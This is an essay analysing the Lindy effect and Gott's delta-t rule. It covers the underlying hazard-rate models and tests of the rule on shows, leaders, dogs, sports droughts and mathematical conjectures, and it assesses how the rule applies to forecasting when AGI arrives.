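The same mathematics describes a population of things with different hazard rates. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give an example in which 80% of a population is fragile, with a constant hazard rate of 0.06, and the other 20% is robust, with a constant rate of 0.01. If the unit of time is a year, the population develops like this.

| Years since the start | Fragile share of the survivors | Hazard rate of the whole population |
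|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.050 |
| 25 | 53% | 0.037 |
| 50 | 25% | 0.022 |
| 75 | 9% | 0.014 |

Vaupel and Yashin apply this to people released from prison, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. Each person may gradually become less likely to reoffend, or there may be two groups with constant rates, and the group with the higher rate mostly reoffends early. The population's falling rate fits both explanations. Ord notes that we could distinguish them if we could inspect each member of the population closely, or repeat the experiment many times on the same member.

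Searches can show the same pattern. Over the century before 1985, finding a given amount of oil took more and more drilling. Vaupel and Yashin point out that this could happen even if geologists were steadily getting better, because they tend to find the biggest and easiest fields first. In the same way, a goal that people have pursued for decades without success may be one of the hard ones.

Taleb accepts this kind of explanation for technologies, remarking that the ones prone to aging are already dead. But it undermines his claim that the Lindy effect holds at every level of detail, for each type of car as well as for cars in general. For example, a mixture of many radioactive isotopes shows the effect because the less stable atoms tend to decay first, but a single isotope doesn't show it.

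A temporary fall in a mixed population's hazard rate is also not enough to produce a Lindy effect. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, the hazard rates of both groups grow exponentially, one at twice the rate of the other. The overall hazard rate climbs to about 0.06 at age 40, drops to about 0.015 at age 50 because the faster-aging group has died out, and then climbs again. Between ages 40 and 50, the median remaining lifetime still falls from about 23 years to about 17.

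### A random walk that ends at zero

Taleb has since proposed another mechanism, a random walk with an absorbing barrier. For example, a café opens with $100,000 in the bank. Its balance then changes at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, and the change over a year has a standard deviation of $50,000. The café closes when the balance reaches zero, which is the absorbing barrier.

Most cafés that survive for many years have wandered far from zero. Their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of their age, and the time they need to wander back grows with the square of that distance, so their remaining time is proportional to their age. The exponent is 1/2, so the median remaining time is three times the age.

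This holds only once the café is old enough for its opening balance not to matter, though Ord describes it as always true. At six years, the café in the example has a 54% chance of lasting at least eighteen more, and that chance approaches 50% as the café ages. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025), a physics text on such walks, derives that the walk eventually reaches the barrier with probability 1, but that the mean time it takes is infinite.

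Here the café's robustness changes over time, unlike in the case of an unknown constant rate, but its age is still only evidence of that robustness. An old café probably has a healthy balance, even though it was as likely to lose money as to make it in every year of its life.

The result depends on the walk having no drift. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, show that if the walk drifts toward the barrier, the hazard rate eventually settles at a constant level and the Lindy effect disappears. That rate is (μ/σ)²/2, where μ is the average drift per year and σ is the standard deviation of the change over a year. For a café that loses $25,000 in an average year, with a standard deviation of $50,000, the rate is 0.125 per year. Doubling the average loss quadruples the rate.

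The hazard rate mostly falls when things start close to the barrier and mostly rises when they start far away. Aalen and Gjessing suggest this as a reason the death rate after a heart attack is very high at first and then drops sharply. All the patients start close to death, and many soon move away from it. Earlier work had explained the same data by assuming that the frailest patients die first.

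When the walk represents an unmet goal, reaching the barrier means success. Researchers try to move toward the barrier, so a random walk with no drift is a poor model unless they make no progress on average.

### Things that wear out

Ord also shows that the Lindy effect can survive a rising hazard rate. Suppose the rate at age t is k × t^b, where the forecaster knows the power b but not the scale k, and again gives equal probability to every k between zero and K. At high ages, the average over all the possible scales is approximately

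S(t) = (b + 1) / (K × t^(b+1))

This is a Pareto tail with exponent b + 1. If b is 1, the hazard rate rises in proportion to age, so the café's true rate doubles between ages six and twelve. But the forecaster's median for its remaining time also doubles, from two and a half years to five. Reaching twelve is such strong evidence of a low k that it outweighs the effect of aging, and the forecaster's estimate of the hazard rate falls from 1/3 per year to 1/6.

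Higher powers weaken the effect but don't remove it. If b is 9, the exponent is 10 and the median remaining time is only 7% of the café's age, but it still rises as the café gets older. Ord's formula also covers hazard rates that fall with age, as long as b is above −1. If the rate falls faster than 1/t, the thing has some chance of lasting forever.

If the hazard rate rises exponentially, the median remaining time levels off instead of continuing to grow with age. Suppose the café's hazard rate doubles every eight years, and the forecaster does not know its scale and gives equal weight to a very wide range. The median remaining time is then about four years at age six and about seven at age twenty-four, and it approaches but never exceeds eight years, which is one doubling time. This applies to AGI if growing effort has made the hazard rate of the search rise exponentially.

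Ord suggests that an exponential rise may explain why human lifespans do not show even the broad Lindy effect. Taleb attributes this to people being perishable, but so are frogs, grasses and many insects. Ord notes that some of these species show the effect over much of their lives because so many of their young die early.

### Empirical and epistemic Lindy effects

Frogs show what Ord calls an *empirical* Lindy effect, a pattern in how long they live that biologists can check by counting deaths at each age. In an *epistemic* Lindy effect, a forecaster's estimate of how much longer something will last rises with its age because of what the forecaster does not know, as with a single atom of an unknown isotope. No experiment on lifetimes can refute an epistemic effect, but a critic can challenge the prior and the model behind it, or produce further evidence.

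When forecasters know the distribution of lifetimes, their estimates of remaining lifetime rise with age only if the average remaining lifetime really does. They come close to knowing the distribution for human lifespans. Life tables summarize millions of deaths, so we learn almost nothing new about human mortality when one more person reaches 70.

There has been only one search for AGI, so nobody can observe an empirical Lindy effect across AGI searches. A forecaster can look for one among other unmet goals, and a record of other goals would test that argument. Alternatively, the forecaster can argue for an epistemic effect from uncertainty about how hard AGI is, but this argument depends on their prior for its difficulty.

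### Balanced but inaccurate

Ord calls the current age the *Lindy estimate* of the remaining time. He shows that if someone made this estimate for every person in every year of their life, half of the estimates would be too low and half too high, whatever the distribution of lifetimes. For a man who lives to 80, each estimate before his fortieth birthday is too low and each one after it is too high. Ord describes such estimates as perfectly calibrated in this sense.

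But the errors are large. The man's estimated remaining time is 10 years at age 10, when he has 70 left, and 70 years at age 70, when he has 10 left. Over his whole life, the average error is 40 years.

A life table predicts how much longer a person will live much better than the Lindy effect does. With death rates like those of American men, which double roughly every eight years, the median remaining time is about 61 years at age 20, 41 at 40 and 15 at 70. The Lindy estimates are 20, 40 and 70. The estimate for a 40-year-old is almost right, but only because 40 is near the middle of a typical life.

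The median from the life table is balanced too, and it has the smallest average error of any estimate based on age. Unlike the Lindy estimate, it is balanced at each age separately. The two estimates are the same only if the median remaining time always equals the current age, as in a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.

Within a single search, too, half of the Lindy estimates are too short and half are too long. Suppose someone makes a Lindy estimate every year from 1956 until AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2036, the estimates made before 1996 are too short and those made after 1996 are too long, including the 2026 estimate of seventy more years. If it arrives in 2156, the 2026 estimate is too short. Half of the estimates are too short in either case, so we can't use this balance to tell which case we are in.

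## How such forecasts have done outside AI

Gott has tested his rule several times, mostly by forecasting how long things such as shows and governments would last. A few of his forecasts concern events that people are waiting for, which are more like the arrival of AGI. Most of these tests measure how often the outcome falls within the 95% interval, and very few check the median.

### Shows, leaders and a government

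On May 27, 1993, the day his paper came out, Gott looked up all 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker*. He phoned the theaters to ask how long each had been open, then waited for them to close. Gott reported that by 2007, 40 had closed, all within their 95% intervals, and the other four had outlived their lower limits. If the shows were independent and the intervals exact, we would expect about two shows to fall outside their intervals, with about a 10% chance that none would.

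His largest test covered the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the same day. Assuming that nobody stays in office past the age of 100, the interval was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case still open. Excluding the open case, the success rate is 94.6%, almost exactly the 95% that the rule predicts.

Three mathematicians at the University of Southampton, Peter Landsberg, Jeff Dewynne and Colin Please, applied the rule to the British government in September 1993. The Conservative Party had been in power for 14 years, so the mathematicians gave it a 95% chance of staying in power for another 4.3 months to 546 years. It lost power in May 1997, just over three and a half years later.

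Anyone who followed British politics could have made a more useful forecast. The last general election had been in April 1992, and the law required another within about five years. If we treat the next election as a coin toss, the Conservatives had a 50% chance of losing power by mid-1997. The delta-t rule implied about a 20% chance by then, with a median date of 2007.

### Why the 95% interval is easy to hit

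The upper end of Gott's 95% interval is 1,521 times the lower end, and an interval that wide can be right under very different assumptions about lifetimes. In 1993 Gott predicted that the journal *Nature* would last between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. Caves objects that anyone could have given a similar interval without analysis. Under Caves's own model of *Nature*, which assumes a constant hazard rate, Gott's interval also has a 95% chance of being right, although the journal is far less likely to last for centuries than under Gott's rule.

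The same thing happens with Pareto distributions. Gott's interval is right exactly 95% of the time whether the exponent is 1, as his rule assumes, or 2. But with an exponent of 2, half as many things last at least twice as long as they already have. We therefore can't use the success rate for the 313 leaders to determine which exponent is closer to the truth.

The interval works even for people, whose lifespans do not show the Lindy effect. If a man lives to 80, a forecast made at any time between his second and seventy-eighth birthdays is right, which covers 95% of his life. Gott calculates from actuarial tables that the interval will be right for 96% of the people alive in May 1993. He was 46 then, and has noted that he outlived his lower limit of 1.2 more years. Caves points out that the same rule gave Gott a 1/3 chance of living past 139.

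Gott also compares three forecasts for Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the *Nature* paper came out and left office 2,795 days later.

| Information used | 95% interval for the remaining time | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton's time in office | 3 to 4,953 days | 1,521 |
| How long earlier presidents served | 72 to 4,295 days | 60 |
| Earlier presidents and the Constitution | 226 to 2,796 days | 12 |

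All three intervals contain the right answer, the last one by a single day. Gott compares the rule to an X-ray telescope that can only place a source within a large box. A better telescope may narrow the box, but that doesn't make the larger one wrong. The comparison is a fair defense of the interval, but not of the probabilities inside it. The rule gave Clinton a 9% chance (127/1,461) of completing the four-year term he had just begun, even though most earlier presidents had completed theirs.

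### Do half of all things last as long again?

The median is harder to get right by chance than the 95% interval. Gott reports success rates only for the interval, but he gives dates for some individual cases, which we can use to roughly check the median. The table lists fourteen of these cases in order of age in 1993, with the length of Elizabeth II's reign updated.

| Case | Age in 1993 | Remaining time | Lasted as long again? |
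|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* | 7 days | 10 days | Yes |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 days | 2.1 years | Yes |
| Clinton's presidency | 127 days | 7.7 years | Yes |
| *Oleanna* | 226 days | 234 days | Yes |
| *The Will Rogers Follies* | 2.1 years | 101 days | No |
| *Miss Saigon* | 2.1 years | 7.7 years | Yes |
| John Major as prime minister | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | Yes |
| Democratic control of the US Senate | 6.4 years | 1.6 years | No |
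| *Cats* | 10.6 years | 7.3 years | No |
| Marriage of Charles and Diana | 11.8 years | 3.3 years | No |
| Saddam Hussein's presidency | 13.9 years | 9.9 years | No |
| British Conservative government | 14 years | 3.6 years | No |
| Democratic control of the US House | 38.4 years | 1.6 years | No |
| Reign of Elizabeth II | 41.3 years | 29.3 years | No |

Six of the fourteen lasted as long again, which is close to half, but all six are among the seven youngest. If age made no difference, the chance of all six falling in the younger half would be about 1 in 430. The cases are not a random sample, and some overlap. For example, the Democrats lost the House and the Senate in the same election. Still, the results fit Caves's warning that the rule can be right about a mixed group while giving forecasts that are too short for its young members and too long for its old ones.

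*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a forum post, tests the median forecast as a single best guess, using the wooden carts in which swimmers used to change clothes. Bathing machines lasted about 185 years, from 1735 or earlier to the early 1920s. In the post, a forecast is correct if the total lifespan it predicts is within 25% of the actual one. Someone who always assumed that bathing machines were halfway through their existence would have been correct only from 1805 to 1851, a quarter of the time.

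The result is sound, but it would be the same for anything, not just bathing machines. Twice a thing's age is within 25% of its total lifespan only when the thing is between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through. The post also searches for the best multiplier, and finds that assuming a total lifespan of 1.25 times the present age is correct 40% of the time. That also holds for anything, and it works by always predicting that the end is fairly near.

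### Caves's dogs

Caves wanted a bet that would settle within a few years, so he chose dogs. In October and December 1999 he e-mailed his physics department at the University of New Mexico and collected the names, breeds and birth dates of 24 dogs. He put a notarized list of them in his personnel file. The delta-t rule gives each dog a 50% chance of reaching twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favor.

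If Gott trusted the rule, he should have expected to gain $500 per dog, or $3,000 in total, with only an 11% chance of losing money overall. He refused the bets, saying "I don't do bets." In May and June 2008, Caves contacted the owners and learned that all six dogs had died before reaching twice their age when he offered the bets. Caves would have won $6,000, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 64 under the rule.

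Gott replied that his rule applies to a random dog from the list, or to all 24 together, but not to the oldest or youngest, which are "special by definition". By April 2000, all 24 dogs had outlived their lower limits. Only two, the puppies Brandy and Koko, could outlive their upper limits without breaking the longevity record of 29.4 years, so Gott expected the 95% interval to be right for at least 22 of the 24.

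Gott is probably right about that, but it doesn't answer Caves, who was testing the median for dogs of known age. Gott also says that the rule should work for your own dog, because your dog is unlikely to be special. But if your dog is twelve, you know it is old. A forecaster has to know roughly how long dogs live to decide whether a dog's age makes it special, and someone who knows that no longer needs the rule. Caves complains that Gott makes forecasts for individual things of known age but defends them only for a whole sample chosen without regard to age.

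In 2007 Brian Weatherson offered to bet on the survival of things he expected to last longer than the rule implied. The World Wide Web was about 15 years old, so the rule gave it a slightly less than even chance of surviving until 2025. The iPhone was three weeks old, so the rule gave it an even chance of lasting another three weeks. Australia had had a population of more than four million for about 100 years, so the rule gave it about a 90% chance of still having that many people eleven years later. Weatherson would have won all three bets.

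These bets are weaker evidence than the dogs, because Weatherson picked cases where he could see that the rule was too pessimistic. One of his readers accused Gott of the opposite, arguing that shows, restaurants and prime ministers make the rule look good because they often fail early and then become more stable. Another pointed out that the web's chance of disappearing depends on how many people use it, since four users might all quit soon but four million would not. In 2007 the number of users was a much better guide to the web's future than its age.

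### Baseball titles and stock market records

In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott gave a 95% probability that they would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077, if the team still existed. They won in 2005. Under his rule, the chance of a win that soon was 10%. Caves compares this with a simple model in which each of the 30 major-league clubs has an equal chance of winning every year, which gives the White Sox a 26% chance.

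In 2008 Caves did the same calculation for the Chicago Cubs, who had not won a title since 1908. The rule gave them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without one, while assuming that every club is equally likely to win each year gave 3.5%. Caves argued that players, managers and owners all change in much less than 99 years, so a bad club has many opportunities to improve, though he did not think that all clubs are equally likely to win. The Cubs won in 2016, their ninth season counting from 2008. The rule had given them an 8% chance of a title by then, and the assumption of equal chances gave 26%.

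Two clubs are a small sample, and the four longest droughts as of 1996 make a slightly better one. They belonged to the Cubs, the White Sox, the Boston Red Sox (since 1918) and Cleveland (since 1948). Three of the four ended within twenty years, the last when the Cubs beat Cleveland. If we treat the clubs as independent, the chance of three or more droughts ending in that time is about 4% under the delta-t rule and about 30% if every club is equally likely to win each title. The equal-chances forecast has an advantage that few forecasts have, because some club wins the title almost every year.

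The rule did better on the stock market. On October 20, 1999, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter asked Gott when the Dow Jones average would next have a record one-day fall. The existing record, 554 points, had stood for 723 days. Gott gave a 95% probability that the next record would come between November 7, 1999 and the end of 2076, unless people stopped recording the index first. On April 14, 2000, 177 days after the interview, the Dow fell 617 points. Under the rule, the chance of a new record by then was 20%.

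A simple model of records does worse. It assumes that each day's change is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, so the time since the last record is irrelevant. The chance of a new record within x years is still x/(x + A), as in the delta-t rule, but A is the age of the whole index, which was 103 years. This gives a chance of only 0.5%.

The model fails because the distribution of falls in points changes as the index rises, with the same percentage fall becoming a larger number of points. The 554-point fall in 1997 was about 7% of the index, but by October 1999 a fall of about 5.5% would have been as many points. The hazard rate for a new record was therefore rising, whereas the delta-t rule implies a falling one. The rule still gave a reasonable forecast, even though it didn't account for the rising index.

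### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures are a closer match to AGI than baseball titles, because people work on them for decades with no guarantee that anyone will succeed. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, took their data from Wikipedia's list of conjectures and found dates for 144. Mathematicians had settled 60 of these by January 2012, and the other 84 were still open.

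The simplest model that fit was a constant hazard rate of about 1% a year, which means an average wait of 100 years. Hisano and Sornette could not rule out several other distributions. They also thought the list left out many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few years or decades, since these are less likely to become famous. Another complication is that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population.

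If every open conjecture has a constant 1% chance of being resolved each year, the median remaining time is 69 years regardless of age. The delta-t rule gives a median of 10 years for a ten-year-old conjecture and 150 years for a 150-year-old one. If the constant rate is right, the rule's predictions are too early for young conjectures and too late for old ones. Gott's fourteen cases showed the same pattern.

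Hisano and Sornette were responding to a forecast about P versus NP, the question, posed in 1971, of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that it had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024, based on how long it had taken to solve 18 other problems. A reader objected that this method leaves out unsolved problems, which biases the estimate toward short waits.

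Hisano and Sornette's own figure for the chance of a solution by 2024 was 41%, but this looks like a mistake. It is exactly what a 1% annual rate gives for the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, and by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years. For the remaining twelve years, the same rate gives 11% and the delta-t rule gives 23%. The problem was still open in 2024, which is mild evidence for the lower figures.

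### The proofs of 2026

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). At the end of 2025, when the hypothesis was 166 years old, the delta-t rule gave a 0.6% chance of a proof in the following year and a median proof date of 2191.

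On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct and proves the right statement.

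In September, an OpenAI system had solved another famous problem by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) puts the question's age at roughly 90 years, so the rule would have given it about a 1% chance of being solved in 2026.

These two cases look like strong evidence against the rule, but we chose them because someone had solved the problems. If there were a hundred open problems as old as the Riemann hypothesis, the rule implies that one would be solved every year or two. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar complaint about reports of AI proofs, calling them "a numerator without a denominator". Companies announce their successes but seldom say how many problems their systems attempted.

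To avoid this, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI models a budget of $300 for each problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other models solved none. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. More than 90% of the problems on each of the three lists stayed open.

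The Millennium Prize Problems were also chosen without these results in mind. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven in 2000, and six were still open at the start of 2026. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI set its model to work on all six on September 1. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked at once, for about 88 hours.

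The delta-t rule does well on this list over the 26 years from 2000 to 2026, but badly for 2026 alone. If we date each problem from when it was first posed, the rule predicts a little over two solutions in the 26 years. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and AI helped to settle two more problems in the autumn of 2026. For 2026 alone, the rule gave each open problem a chance of between about 0.6% and 2%. If we treat the problems as independent, the chance of two or more solutions that year was well below 1%. A constant rate of 1% does no better for that year.

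But the problems were not independent. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems in the last few months. Many long waits ended together because one new method became available, so as evidence about the rule, these solutions are closer to one surprise than to dozens. A forecaster who looks only at each problem's age can therefore be about right over decades and still miss the year when many of them are solved.

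### Where the hazard rate falls, stays flat or rises

Survival studies can test the assumption behind the rule more directly by measuring how the hazard rate changes with age. The political scientists Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle studied 2,256 leaders for their 1991 book *Of Time and Power* and found that the longer leaders had held power, the less likely they were to lose it. Gott quotes their conclusion that time in power was a better predictor than any other variable they examined.

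This is a Lindy effect in the broad sense, but it doesn't necessarily mean that leaders get stronger. The sample mixes leaders who face regular elections with dictators who do not, and the leaders easiest to remove tend to go first. For an individual leader, the rules of office may matter much more than the average pattern, as they did for Clinton.

Companies show a different pattern. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. It found that companies of all ages disappeared at roughly the same rate, about half of them within a decade, many through mergers or takeovers rather than bankruptcy. At that rate, a company that has been trading for forty years has about a 6% chance of lasting another forty, and a two-year-old company has an 87% chance of lasting another two. The delta-t rule gives both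 companies a 50% chance.

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues (2023) analyzed hundreds of premodern states. They found that a state's risk of collapse or replacement rose steeply with age over roughly its first two centuries, then leveled off.

The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people take such differences into account. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), they asked participants to predict a total from one number, such as a man's lifespan from his present age or a film's total earnings from its earnings so far. They compared the answers with the best predictions possible given the real distributions of these quantities.

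The typical answers were close to the best predictions for most of the questions. People predicted that a young man would live to about the average age and that a very old man would live only a little longer. For film earnings, they multiplied the present figure. The delta-t rule would double the present figure every time, so it would predict that a man of 80 will live to 160. Participants did worse when asked how long an Egyptian pharaoh would reign. They seemed to know what kind of distribution to expect, but overestimated how long reigns typically lasted.

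## From things that last to goals that stay unmet

A forecaster who applies the delta-t rule to AGI treats the search for it much like a Broadway show, which opened on one date and will close on another. The argument has four premises:

1. The search for AGI began at a known date, usually 1956.
2. The search will end when someone builds AGI.
3. The present is an ordinary moment in the search.
4. Nothing else we know has any bearing on how long the search will last.

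If all four are true, the median remaining time equals the time already spent. A search that began in 1956 is seventy years old in December 2026, so AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2096 and a 12.5% chance (10/80) of arriving within ten years.

Gott made the same assumptions about the Berlin Wall, but everyone agreed on when the wall went up and whether it was still standing. With AGI, people disagree about when the search began, what would end it, and whether it is already over. It is also harder to assume that the forecaster is ignorant. A tourist in Berlin could plausibly know nothing relevant to the wall's future, but a forecaster in 2026 knows that AI research has grown enormously and can look up how well AI systems perform. This knowledge also makes it harder to call the present an ordinary moment.

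### Searches that make progress

Another difference is that a search can accumulate progress toward its own end, whereas the Berlin Wall's first twenty years were not progress toward its fall.

Suppose an archivist is looking for a letter that is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 boxes, and opens one box a day. At the start, the median time to find it is 500 days. After 900 days without success, only 100 boxes are left. The median remaining time is then 50 days, whereas the delta-t rule would give 900 days.

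But suppose the archivist does not know the size of the archive, which is equally likely to have 1,000 boxes or 10,000. The median search time at the start is then 909 days. After 900 empty boxes, the odds are about 9 to 1 that the archive is the larger size, because the letter would probably have turned up by now in a small one. The median remaining time has risen to about 4,050 days, because the evidence that the archive is large outweighs the progress made in searching it.

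So the accumulation of progress in AI research refutes the argument only if forecasters can tell how much work is left. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar result with a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order before they get AGI. In the first few decades, this model made AGI less likely than a model in which every year has the same unknown chance of success. After that, the two models' annual chances were within a factor of two of each other. They were this close because Davidson made no assumption about how many steps researchers had completed by 2020, so there might have been only one left.

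### When the search began

Forecasters can choose from several start dates for the search, and the delta-t rule's prediction depends heavily on which one they use. The table assumes that the search can end only with AGI.

| Start | What happened | Chance of AGI within ten years | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence | 12% | 2102 |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop | 12.5% | 2096 |
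| 1997 | The phrase "artificial general intelligence" | 26% | 2055 |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 28% | 2052 |
| 2012 | AlexNet, an image-recognition system, popularizes deep neural networks | 42% | 2040 |
| 2017 | The transformer, the design behind today's language models | 53% | 2035 |

Choosing 1950 or 1956 as the starting year makes almost no difference, because six years is a small fraction of seventy, but choosing 2012 or 2017 changes the chance of AGI within ten years by eleven percentage points.

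These forecasts also contradict one another, because all six searches end with the same event, whereas two plays can close on different nights. AGI cannot have both a 12.5% chance and a 53% chance of arriving by 2036, so the forecaster needs a reason to prefer one starting date over the others.

Davidson suggests counting from the point at which earlier failures stop telling us much about the chance of success. This is the best argument for starting in 2000. If AGI needs about as much computing power as a human brain, researchers in the 1960s were bound to fail, and their failure is no evidence that the problem is hard for people with better computers. But nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs. *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, a 2015 blog post, sets out the delta-t argument with a 1950 start. A comment below it considers starting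 in 2000 instead, but describes this as "more circular" because the computing power needed is unknown.

A forecaster might date the search for AGI from 2012 or 2017 because today's AI systems descend from methods that researchers introduced in those years. But forecasters know this only in hindsight. In the 1980s, many companies had high hopes for expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. A forecaster in 1985 who dated the search from 1980 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 1990. Hardly anyone would use that start date now, because expert systems did not lead to today's systems. Someone who always counts from the latest promising method will always conclude that the search is young and AGI is near. The progress since 2012 may be a good reason to expect AGI soon, but the elapsed time adds little to a forecast based on that progress.

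The 1956 date does not depend on hindsight in this way. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop included the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, so the participants stated the aim at the time. According to the *Timeline of AI timelines*, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon put it even more plainly in 1965, when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do".

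It is less clear that the search has been continuous since then. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes the people who took up the name AGI as a small group working through an "AI winter", a period when enthusiasm for the field had collapsed. Ben Goertzel, one of them, recalls that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". If the search more or less stopped and then resumed, one could argue for counting from when it resumed, as one would for a Broadway revival. But the earlier failures would still be some evidence that AGI is hard.

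One could also start counting much earlier, since people imagined artificial minds long before computers. If the count starts in 5000 BC, the delta-t rule gives AGI a 0.14% chance of arriving within ten years. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the longer work, also considers this date, but gives less weight to ancient years because technology advanced slowly then. With that adjustment, the early start lowers Davidson's highest estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 to around 5%, and has little effect on the lowest ones.

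The start date matters so much to the delta-t rule because the rule uses no other information about how hard AGI is. Davidson's method adds some by specifying the chance of success in the first year of research. Setting that chance at 1 in 100 has the same effect as adding 99 years to the age of the search. The chance of AGI within the next ten years is then about 6% with a 1956 start and 8% with a 2017 start, instead of the delta-t rule's 12.5% and 53%. So the start date matters much less to a forecaster who has even a rough opinion about how hard AGI is.

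### Other ways for the search to end

The delta-t rule estimates when the search for AGI will end, whatever the cause. Researchers might give up, run out of money or learn that AGI is impossible, or a catastrophe might stop them. The 2015 blog post used the growth of AI research to argue that AI would almost certainly arrive by 2035. Because that growth could stop for other reasons, a reader suggested concluding only that it would have stopped by then.

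Gott's forecast for human spaceflight was about when people would abandon it. In a later warning, which Centauri Dreams (2012) quotes, he gave a 50% chance that people would stop going into space within another 48 years, as the Egyptians stopped building pyramids. Forecasters who apply the same calculation to AGI usually assume that the search will end in success.

Even if the rule is right about how long the search will last, it therefore gives only an upper bound on the chance of AGI by a given date. If the search has an 80% chance of ending with AGI, regardless of when it ends, the chance of AGI within ten years drops from 12.5% to 10%, and the median year moves from 2096 to 2143. If the chance of the search ending with AGI is 50% or less, there is no median year, because the probability of AGI never reaches one half. The bound is not quite strict, since people could revive an abandoned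 search.

These other endings probably require only a small correction over ten years, because AI companies are spending heavily and show no sign of losing interest. Over seventy years these endings matter more, since enthusiasm can collapse, as it did in the AI winters.

A proof of impossibility can also end a long search. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, mention an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős that AI showed to be false in May 2026. Anyone who spent those decades trying to prove it was looking for a proof that did not exist. A comparable result for AGI is hard to imagine, because human brains already do what AGI is supposed to do. Still, AGI could be impossible in practice, or so expensive that nobody ever builds it.

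Davidson gives an initial weight of 10% to 20% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This is a problem for anyone who uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives nearly the same forecasts as the delta-t rule. If AGI is possible and each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives seventy failures in a row a probability of only 1 in 71. If AGI is impossible, those failures were certain. A forecaster who started in 1956 with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible should have raised it to 89% by now, which leaves about a 1.4% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

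That seems far too pessimistic. The pessimism comes from Laplace's rule, which gives researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and so makes a long failure very surprising. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, Davidson's preferred figure, seventy years of failure are unsurprising, and the probability that AGI is impossible rises only from 10% to 12%. The delta-t rule can give a sensible forecast for AGI only if the forecaster directly chooses today's probability that AGI is impossible, instead of calculating it from the record since 1956.

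### Whether the search is already over

If someone has already built AGI, there is no remaining time to forecast. Several people said in 2026 that AGI had already been built, but they disagreed about when.

Willison (2026) quotes the writer Robin Sloan, who declared in January that AGI was here and that we would never know exactly when it arrived. Sloan's reason was that language models are general, while earlier landmarks such as AlexNet were each built for one purpose. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that the language models of the time qualified as AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

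Nvidia's Jensen Huang has announced the arrival of AGI at least twice. Kahn (2026) reported the first announcement in March, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted the second, was released more than five months later.

The most careful case comes from four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, in a comment for *Nature*. According to Johnson's article for the university, they proposed three rising levels of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They argued that language models had reached the first two, and that this was enough, since few humans reach the third. On their view, demanding perfect reliability or mastery of every subject asks for more than any human can do.

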